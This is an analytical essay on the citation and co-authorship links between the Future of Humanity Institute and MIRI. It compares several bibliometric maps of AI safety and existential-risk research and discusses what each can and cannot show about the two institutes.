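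The chapters mattered to MIRI too. The forum post *Three new papers on AI risk* lists only five peer-reviewed publications for 2000 to 2011, including these two chapters. Yudkowsky wrote four of the five. MIRI's researchers went on to cite the AI chapter in both agendas. It counts there as MIRI's own work because the rule is based on a chapter's author, not the book's editors.

By the time Ord wrote *The Precipice*, FHI had its own AI researchers. His section on unaligned AI is only thirteen pages long, but readers in MIRI's circle have found it useful. A user of LessWrong, where MIRI's researchers had long published, copied out the whole section in a post titled *The best way so far to explain AI risk* because it was the best short explanation the user had found.

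The bibliography of MacAskill's *What We Owe The Future* has ten entries by Bostrom, including *Superintelligence*, but only one, the 2001 MIRI report *Creating Friendly AI*, by Yudkowsky, MIRI's best-known writer. MacAskill also cites Bryan Caplan's chapter on totalitarianism from *Global Catastrophic Risks*, but not Yudkowsky's chapter on AI in the same book, which is a later and better-known statement of his argument.

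The 5% share is uncertain because the entries from A to Caplan and from UK to Z over-represent FHI. They include Armstrong and Bostrom, but few of MIRI's frequent authors besides Yudkowsky. Muehlhauser, Shulman, Soares and Taylor would all come between Caplan and UK.

In the same alphabetical sections of the reference lists, *Superintelligence* is the only source that MacAskill shares with either MIRI agenda. This is consistent with later authors knowing MIRI's arguments through Bostrom's book, but a shared reference does not show what either author took from the book. Most of MacAskill's other AI references there concern recent machine learning, such as programs that predict the shapes of proteins or play the video game StarCraft.

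MacAskill relied on FHI for much besides AI. In What We Owe The Future's *End Notes*, he cites Armstrong and Sandberg's estimate that 4.3 billion galaxies are within reach, alongside Ord's figure of about 20 billion. He thanks Ord for pointing out how long a few stars will keep shining, and uses a paper by Allan Dafoe and a colleague on early plans to control nuclear weapons. MIRI had published little on these subjects. Its publication list includes a 2015 report by Katja Grace on the physicist Leó Szilárd and the danger of nuclear weapons, but no title about stars or galaxies, so MacAskill's choice of sources here is weak evidence of his opinion of MIRI.

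### Sources that only one side used

Twenty of the 56 references in Soares and Fallenstein's agenda are not about AI. Fifteen of these cover logic, probability, statistics, causation, games or decisions, and include work by the logician Kurt Gödel. Soares and Fallenstein needed this work partly for MIRI's research on logical uncertainty. The counted parts of MacAskill's bibliography contain no works on mathematical logic.

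Those parts include at least seven works on population ethics, and neither MIRI agenda cites any of them. Soares and Fallenstein cite only one work of moral philosophy, MacAskill's doctoral thesis at Oxford, for the problem of how to act when unsure which moral claims are true. They state the problem but don't try to solve it, and say that they "largely leave the philosophical questions aside".

Both institutes drew on the philosopher David Lewis, but for different problems, a difference that a count of cited authors would miss. Soares and Fallenstein cite him on causal decision theory and on why two famous puzzles about choice are the same. Bostrom used Lewis's account of what makes something valuable to a person.

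These technical differences make the institutes' methods fairly independent, but their reasons for worrying about AI may not be. MIRI's theorems and MacAskill's case in population ethics for caring about future people do not depend on each other, so a mistake in one would not affect the other. But both institutes relied on Omohundro and Bostrom for the argument that most goals lead an AI into conflict with people, so a mistake in that argument would affect both.

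### Has the borrowing faded?

The share of MIRI's references with an FHI author did not decline before 2020. It was 8% in 2014, between 7% and 9% in 2016, and 11% (four of 35) in *Risks from Learned Optimization* (2019). The numbers are too small to show whether the share rose or stayed level.

In the Oxford books, MIRI's share seems to have dropped from 14% in *Superintelligence* to 5% in the counted parts of MacAskill's bibliography. The drop could be due to chance. If MIRI authors still wrote 14% of the AI-related works he cited, a set of 20 would include one or none of theirs about 21% of the time. The books' subjects could also explain it, since Bostrom wrote mostly about machines with dangerous goals, MIRI's main concern, while AI was only one of MacAskill's topics.

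Authors may also have stopped citing ideas that had become widely known. *From Turing's Speculations to an Academic Discipline*, a history of research on existential risks from AI, describes a period when online communities and research centres developed the field and its vocabulary became more standard. It identifies Yudkowsky and Bostrom as the two main researchers of that period. Authors can use a standard term without naming whoever introduced it, so fewer citations don't necessarily mean less influence.

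The reference lists of *Deep Utopia* and *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* would be the best evidence of how the two institutes cited each other later. By the time these books appeared, Bostrom and Yudkowsky had been reading each other for more than twenty years. If each book still cites the other institute mainly for work from before 2015, the institutes probably had a common past but were no longer exchanging many new ideas.

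## What do bibliometric maps of the field show?

No published bibliometric study directly tests whether FHI and MIRI form one cluster or two. Several studies map larger fields that include both institutes, but most could not separate the two even if they were far apart.

### Collaboration between safety organisations

*TAI Safety Bibliographic Database*, by Riedel and Deibel, is the study closest to this question. It collects about 360 papers, books and reports produced from 2016 to 2020 by 17 organisations concerned with AI safety, including FHI and MIRI. "TAI" stands for transformative AI, meaning AI powerful enough to change society profoundly. The database includes work on MIRI's main subjects, decision theory and uncertainty about mathematics.

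Riedel and Deibel present collaboration as a matrix with a row and a column for each organisation. Each cell gives the share of the row organisation's papers that also belong to the column organisation. Two organisations can therefore have different shares for the same joint papers. If one institute had 20 papers, another had 80, and four belonged to both, the shares would be 20% and 5%.

Riedel and Deibel's main rule assigns a paper to an organisation if the paper lists it as an author's affiliation or credits it with funding. This is looser than requiring an author on each institute's staff. Eight of the seventeen papers linked to both FHI and MIRI fall in the database's period. They include *Racing to the Precipice* because Riedel and Deibel date a paper by its final publication, which was in 2016. The rule clearly assigns *Occam's Razor* to both institutes because of Armstrong's two affiliations,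 but it might assign *Risks from Learned Optimization* to MIRI alone.

MIRI's own list has about 25 articles from these years. About 4% of them would also belong to FHI if only *Occam's Razor* counted, and about 32% if all eight papers did. Even the higher figure would be poor evidence that the two staffs worked together, because only two of the eight, *Racing to the Precipice* and *Cheating Death in Damascus*, count as joint papers by author affiliation.

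FHI may have worked more with DeepMind than with MIRI in this period, since Armstrong and Carey wrote at least three papers with DeepMind researchers.

MIRI's secrecy also limits what the matrix can show. Riedel and Deibel note that MIRI had stopped publishing its research by default. Apart from blog posts, its only 2020 papers in the database had been available as preprints for several years. Any joint work between researchers at the two institutes that MIRI kept private would not appear in a count of papers.

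Riedel and Deibel didn't trust their figures for 2020. They counted 50 technical papers from the 17 organisations, down from 73 in 2019, and could not explain the fall. Their count of forum posts and other web content on technical safety rose from 125 to 161, but they had collected these too haphazardly to conclude that researchers had switched from papers to posts.

One reader objected that the database favoured certain organisations. It included a paper with co-authors from DeepMind but left out a similar one by the same first author, from the same year, that had four times as many citations. Riedel agreed that it was biased towards safety organisations. He and Deibel found papers mainly by asking those organisations and searching review articles, and the smaller organisations tended to answer their emails. This bias matters less for FHI and MIRI because both were on the list.

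### Research on catastrophic risk

Jehn and colleagues mapped a broader field that includes pandemics, climate change and food shortages as well as AI. In July 2024 they searched OpenAlex for documents containing "existential risk" or "global catastrophic risk" and found 3,437. They linked documents by bibliographic coupling, which measures how much their reference lists overlap, and identified ten clusters relevant to the field.

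One cluster, "Foundations", contains general works on what existential risk is and why it matters. It overlaps most with "Artificial intelligence" and "Climate change". Jehn and colleagues suggest that the overlap with AI is large because many of the field's early scholars were especially interested in AI.

Cluster size probably explains part of it too. AI and climate change have the most papers, and the overlap between two clusters is the sum of the overlaps between all their pairs of documents. A cluster with twice as many documents would therefore have twice the total even if every pair overlapped equally. A fair comparison would divide each total by the number of pairs.

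The table shows where some works by the two institutes' authors fall.

| Work | Written by people at | Cluster |
|---|---|---|
| Bostrom's 2013 paper on reducing existential risk | FHI | Foundations |
| Ord and colleagues' 2010 paper on estimating very small risks | FHI | Foundations |
| Armstrong and Sandberg's 2013 paper on settling space | FHI | Foundations |
| *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2008) | FHI (one editor), MIRI (two chapters) | Governance |
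| *The Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (2014) | FHI and MIRI | Artificial intelligence |
| *Racing to the Precipice* (2016) | FHI and MIRI | Artificial intelligence |

The two papers in the AI cluster are joint work, and Bostrom is an author of both. The cluster also contains a 2017 paper by Kaj Sotala on futures with extreme suffering, but it came out after his last paper on MIRI's list. Jehn and colleagues mention none of MIRI's mathematical papers in their account of the cluster.

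This absence doesn't mean that MIRI's mathematics was separate from Oxford's work. A MIRI paper had to pass three tests to appear on the map, and a paper on logic could easily fail any of them:

1. OpenAlex had to have a record of it, but MIRI published much of its work as reports and forum posts.
2. It had to contain one of the two phrases, which a proof about logic has no need to use.
3. It had to share references with other documents, but a logician's references overlap little with those of someone writing about climate change or pandemics.

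About half of the 3,437 documents had no connection to the main group, sometimes because their reference lists in OpenAlex were wrong or missing. Goertzel's 2015 comparison of Bostrom and Yudkowsky was among the unconnected documents, even though few articles deal more directly with the ideas of both institutes. After further exclusions, 1,105 documents remained for measuring the overlap between clusters.

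Jehn and colleagues name four institutions where many of the most prolific authors worked, including FHI but not MIRI. This comparison can't come from OpenAlex, which mostly records universities and not the institutes inside them, so the map has no label for FHI. The overlap between the "Foundations" and "Artificial intelligence" clusters can't be used to measure links between FHI and MIRI either, because FHI's authors wrote in both. Jehn and colleagues have published their data and code, so someone could add the institutes by hand.

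### AI risk on a map of all science

In *Exploring Clusters of Research in Three Areas of AI Safety*, Toner and Acharya (2022) looked for AI safety research on a map of all the sciences. The map came from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), an American research centre, and grouped papers by their citation links.

A search for clusters of papers covered three technical subjects: making AI systems reliable under attack or in new conditions, understanding how they work inside, and teaching them what people want. It found eight clusters, containing 15,197 papers in total.

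Toner and Acharya also came across a ninth cluster, on AI risks and the future of AI, which contained 1,268 papers. They judged that about 41% of these were relevant to AI safety. The rest included work on the philosophy of intelligence and on public attitudes to AI. Its four most cited works were:

- Ray Kurzweil's *The Singularity Is Near* (2005)
- *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), in which AI researchers turned philosophical worries into technical problems
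- Bostrom's *Superintelligence*
- the roboticist Hans Moravec's *Mind Children* (1988)

Many of the two institutes' AI papers would probably fall in this cluster, but that would be weak evidence of a close connection. CSET's map had nearly 2,000 AI clusters containing more than 1.9 million papers, or roughly a thousand papers each, while MIRI has listed 118 articles in its entire history. With clusters that large, the map could easily put FHI and MIRI together even if they seldom cited each other, just as it put Kurzweil with Bostrom.

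The clusters also change as new papers arrive. CSET updated its map in August 2021, before Toner and Acharya published, and the clusters they had studied no longer existed in the same form, so they had to give the closest match for each. According to ETO's *Documentation* for the dataset, the clusters now depend on similar titles and abstracts as well as citations, and some have no single clear topic. Two papers could therefore be in the same cluster partly because they use the same words.

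The clearest division on this map is between general writing about the risks of AI and technical research on machine learning. *Concrete Problems* is grouped with the general writing, although it was written for machine learning researchers. The division doesn't separate Oxford from the Bay Area, since Bostrom's book and its more technical successor are in the same cluster.

### Counting words and keywords

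Some studies count papers without linking authors or works. Juric, Sandic and Brcic (2020), in *AI safety*, searched three databases for papers published from 1985 to 2019 on eleven subjects, including fairness, privacy and value alignment. They adjusted their searches until about 90% of the results they sampled were relevant, then counted the papers by year, journal and keyword.

Their results show a field that was growing quickly, mainly because of research on explaining what AI systems do. Much of the field was far from either institute's interests. *Expert Systems with Applications* published more of the technical papers than any other journal, with 249, and 738 papers had genetic algorithms as a keyword. Logical uncertainty and decision theory, which account for much of MIRI's work, were not among the eleven subjects.

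One subject, interruptibility, is close to FHI and MIRI's shared work on shutdown. Juric and colleagues found few papers on it and suggested that some organisations might be working on such subjects without publishing. They named MIRI as one that kept most of its work private for security reasons. A low count in their study could therefore mean either that few people were working on a subject or that the people working on it weren't publishing.

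*AI Safety for Everyone* (2025) maps terms instead of papers. It links two terms when they occur in the same title or abstract of a peer-reviewed paper. The terms form four clusters. The largest is about people, health, society and trust, and another is about cybersecurity. The study presents AI safety as a natural extension of older work on making technology safe.

A bibliometric map depends on which papers it includes. Many of MIRI's technical reports were never published in a journal, so a map of peer-reviewed papers mostly leaves them out. A cluster of words also can't show whether the people who used them had read each other. "Superintelligence" might appear in both an Oxford paper and a Californian one because one author borrowed it from the other, because both had read Good and Vinge, or because it is the usual word.

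### Forum posts

The best evidence that FHI and MIRI worked on the same subjects comes from *Researching Alignment Research* (2022). Kirchner and colleagues combined papers with posts from the Alignment Forum, a website where researchers discuss how to make AI systems do what people want. They wanted to help newcomers, who found the field hard to follow because researchers shared their ideas in so many places. Jehn and colleagues note that only a small fraction of the research Kirchner's team gathered had appeared through ordinary academic channels.

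Kirchner and colleagues sorted the documents into five clusters by the similarity of their text. In the cluster they called "alignment foundations", Armstrong, who worked at FHI, was the leading author, ahead of Scott Garrabrant and Abram Demski of MIRI. None of the seventeen papers linked to both institutes is by Armstrong with either Garrabrant or Demski, so a map of co-authors could place him some distance from them even though their writing was similar.

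Similar text is a weaker link than citation, because Armstrong and Garrabrant might have used the same vocabulary while working separately on different problems. Armstrong's many ties to MIRI also make him an unusual representative of Oxford. Testing whether FHI as a whole belonged in the cluster would require removing him and checking which other Oxford authors remained.

The study also shows how much a map depends on which documents it includes. Jehn and colleagues' corpus contains little technical work from MIRI, so their AI cluster is mostly about risks, ethics and policy. When forum posts are included, MIRI's researchers are among the leading authors in one cluster.

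### A map of 200 papers

In 2026 a group of social science PhD students mapped co-authorship in 200 AI safety papers from 2015 to 2025. They found 1,815 authors at 363 institutions. More than 95% were in a single connected component, but academic and company authors formed distinct clusters within it.

The figure could easily be this high even if most researchers in the field worked only with their own colleagues. The 200 papers have 1,815 different authors, so the average paper has at least nine, and a paper joins the main component if just one of its authors has also written a paper already in it.

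The students also found that the people who connected the network had often changed jobs. Fewer than 10% of the authors had different affiliations on different papers, but this group made up over 60% of the top quarter by betweenness, which measures how often someone lies on the shortest path between two others. Most of the group had moved in mid-career. Carey and Leike show the same pattern on a smaller scale.

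The map is poorly timed for studying FHI and MIRI. Only three of their ten joint papers were published between 2015 and 2025: *Corrigibility*, *Racing to the Precipice* and *Cheating Death in Damascus*. The students' weighting would also make the tie look weak. For each paper by institutions A and B, they give the link a weight of

ln(1 + a × b)

where a and b are the numbers of authors from A and B. Ten authors split five and five give ln 26, or about 3.3, while a split of nine and one gives ln 10, or about 2.3. *Corrigibility*, with one author from FHI and three from MIRI, would get ln 4, or about 1.4. *Cheating Death in Damascus*, with one from each, would get only 0.7. The method rewards contact between several people on each side, which none of the joint papers has.

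Readers objected mainly to the choice of papers. The students had started from well-known works, searched forums and Google Scholar, and checked the result against four reading lists chosen by experts. One critic said that 200 papers were too few and that the students had missed many from training fellowships, which pair new researchers with mentors from other institutions. Adding those might bring the total to 400 or 500. Another pointed out that *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* alone had about 5,000 citations, so a map based on citations could look very different.

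The students agreed that a larger corpus would be an important check and said they planned to try one. They defended choosing papers by hand, saying they feared that keywords would distort a field spread across several disciplines. They had considered using citations but found co-authorship easier to interpret, since an author may cite a paper for many reasons. They also conceded that universities might look too central, because fellows and mentors often list a university as their affiliation.

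The critics are right about the numbers, but the students' answer about keywords is also sound, as the missing mathematics in Jehn and colleagues' map shows. For FHI and MIRI, a map of hand-selected papers could make the institutes look closer than they were, because reading lists favour famous papers, which are more likely than ordinary technical reports to have been discussed at both.

One reader noticed that Anthropic, a San Francisco company, was close to Oxford on the institutional map, while London's DeepMind was close to Berkeley. This suggests that geography explains little about the present field, but the weights of the links would be better evidence, because positions on a network drawing depend partly on the drawing program.

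### Safety and ethics

The largest study of a division within the field compares AI safety with AI ethics and does not examine the institutes. Roytburg and Miller began with 102,329 papers from twelve conferences held between 2020 and 2025. They kept those that contained at least one of 216 keywords, then used a language model to remove irrelevant ones, which left 6,442 papers. A paper with only safety keywords counted as pure safety, one with only ethics keywords as pure ethics, and anything else as mixed. They classified each author by adding up the scores of that author's papers.

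Their headline figure, 83.1% of collaborations within safety or within ethics, seems to leave out a great many people. Roytburg and Miller report separate figures of 73.5% for safety authors and 68.2% for ethics authors, and it is odd for the overall figure to be higher than both. The three numbers fit together if one counts only links between pure authors. Suppose there are 277 links within safety, 214 within ethics and 100 between them:

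- Safety: 277 / (277 + 100) = 73.5%
- Ethics: 214 / (214 + 100) = 68.2%
- Overall: (277 + 214) / (277 + 214 + 100) = 83.1%

The overall figure is higher because it counts the 100 links between the groups only once, whereas each group's figure includes all 100. The figures after removing the best-connected authors fit the same pattern.

The "over 80% of collaborations" figure covers only authors at the two ends. It excludes mixed authors, who were 2,328 of the 4,564 authors in the network, or 51%. An author could be classed as mixed for using a single keyword from the other side, so not all mixed authors worked in both fields.

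The same proportions give a rough modularity for the division. Pure safety authors have 2 × 277 + 100 = 654 link ends, and pure ethics authors have 2 × 214 + 100 = 528. With 591 links in all,

Q = 491/591 − (654/1,182)² − (528/1,182)² = 0.33.

The rough estimates for FHI and MIRI ranged from 0.30 to 0.44. By this measure, safety and ethics are no more sharply divided than the two institutes were. The scores are not strictly comparable, however. People usually write with colleagues at their own institute, so almost any two institutes would have a high score. Leaving out mixed authors probably also raises the score for safety and ethics.

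Another of Roytburg and Miller's tests suggests a modest gap between safety and ethics authors. Of the pairs with one author from each group, 16.9% were connected within five steps along the network, compared with 21.5% when they shuffled the labels at random. The difference is too large to be chance, but even with shuffled labels, most pairs were not connected within five steps.

Roytburg and Miller's study can't show whether FHI and MIRI were close, because it effectively groups both under AI safety from the start. It traces AI safety back to Bostrom and Yudkowsky together. Its safety keywords include "corrigibility", "shutdown problem" and "oracle AI", all subjects that one or both institutes wrote about, so a paper on any of these would count as safety whichever institute it came from. Some of FHI's governance work might have counted as ethics, which would split FHI's work between the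 two categories.

Roytburg and Miller's data also start too late to cover most of the collaboration, since nine of the ten joint papers first appeared before 2015. They left out preprints, reports and posts, partly because authors often post a paper as a preprint and then publish it at a conference. That is reasonable for a study of conferences, but it excludes most of MIRI's usual outlets. The version they published in July 2026 covers the same 6,442 papers and the same years.

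### Has the main division moved?

In AI research today, the division between safety and ethics matters more than the one between Oxford and the Bay Area. It involves thousands of active authors, whereas FHI has closed and MIRI now publishes mostly on policy. Some ethics researchers think that work on future catastrophes takes money and attention away from people AI already harms, while some safety researchers find ethics researchers' recommendations too vague to build into a system.

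But other maps show divisions that could also be the main one. The map of 200 papers separates academics from company researchers, and CSET's map separates general writing about AI risk from technical work. Each study can find only the kinds of division that its labels and links allow. Roytburg and Miller did not test whether authors divided more sharply by employer, country or technical method than by safety and ethics.

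The field has also grown beyond the institutes that started it. In 2026 another group used a language model to classify all 55,794 papers accepted at three leading machine learning conferences since 2019, and counted 2,328 as AI safety papers. Their share of accepted papers rose from 0.3% in 2019 to 8.3% in 2026. Only 27 were about agent foundations, the theory of how idealised agents reason and choose, which includes much of MIRI's mathematics. A known safety organisation or funder was behind five of the nine safety papers in 2019, and behind 150 (about 16%) of the 954 safety papers from 2026 whose full text the group could check.

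A map of present-day AI safety would therefore show little about FHI and MIRI, even if it covered every paper. The two institutes worked together mostly before 2015, and the studies with the clearest information about authors cover only later years. The table compares the main maps on the points relevant to the two institutes.

| Study | Years | Link | Includes reports or posts? | Can separate FHI from MIRI? |
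|---|---|---|---|---|
| Riedel and Deibel | 2016–2020 | Shared papers | Reports, but not posts | Yes |
| Jehn and colleagues | Up to mid-2024 | Shared references | Few | Not without adding labels |
| Toner and Acharya | Up to about 2021 | Citations | Preprints, but not posts | Not without adding labels |
| *Researching Alignment Research* | Up to 2022 | Similar text | Yes | Only through authors' names |
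| Map of 200 papers | 2015–2025 | Co-authorship | Some | Yes, for the few papers it includes |
| Roytburg and Miller | 2020–2025 | Co-authorship | No | Not without adding labels |

No study combines the right years, the right documents and a label for each institute. Riedel and Deibel's database, which anyone may reuse and modify, is probably the best starting point for such a study. It already records which organisation each paper belongs to and contains some papers from before 2016. A researcher would need to complete those earlier years, replace the loose affiliation rule with a check of where each author worked, and add the reference lists. With so few papers, one person could probably do this by hand.
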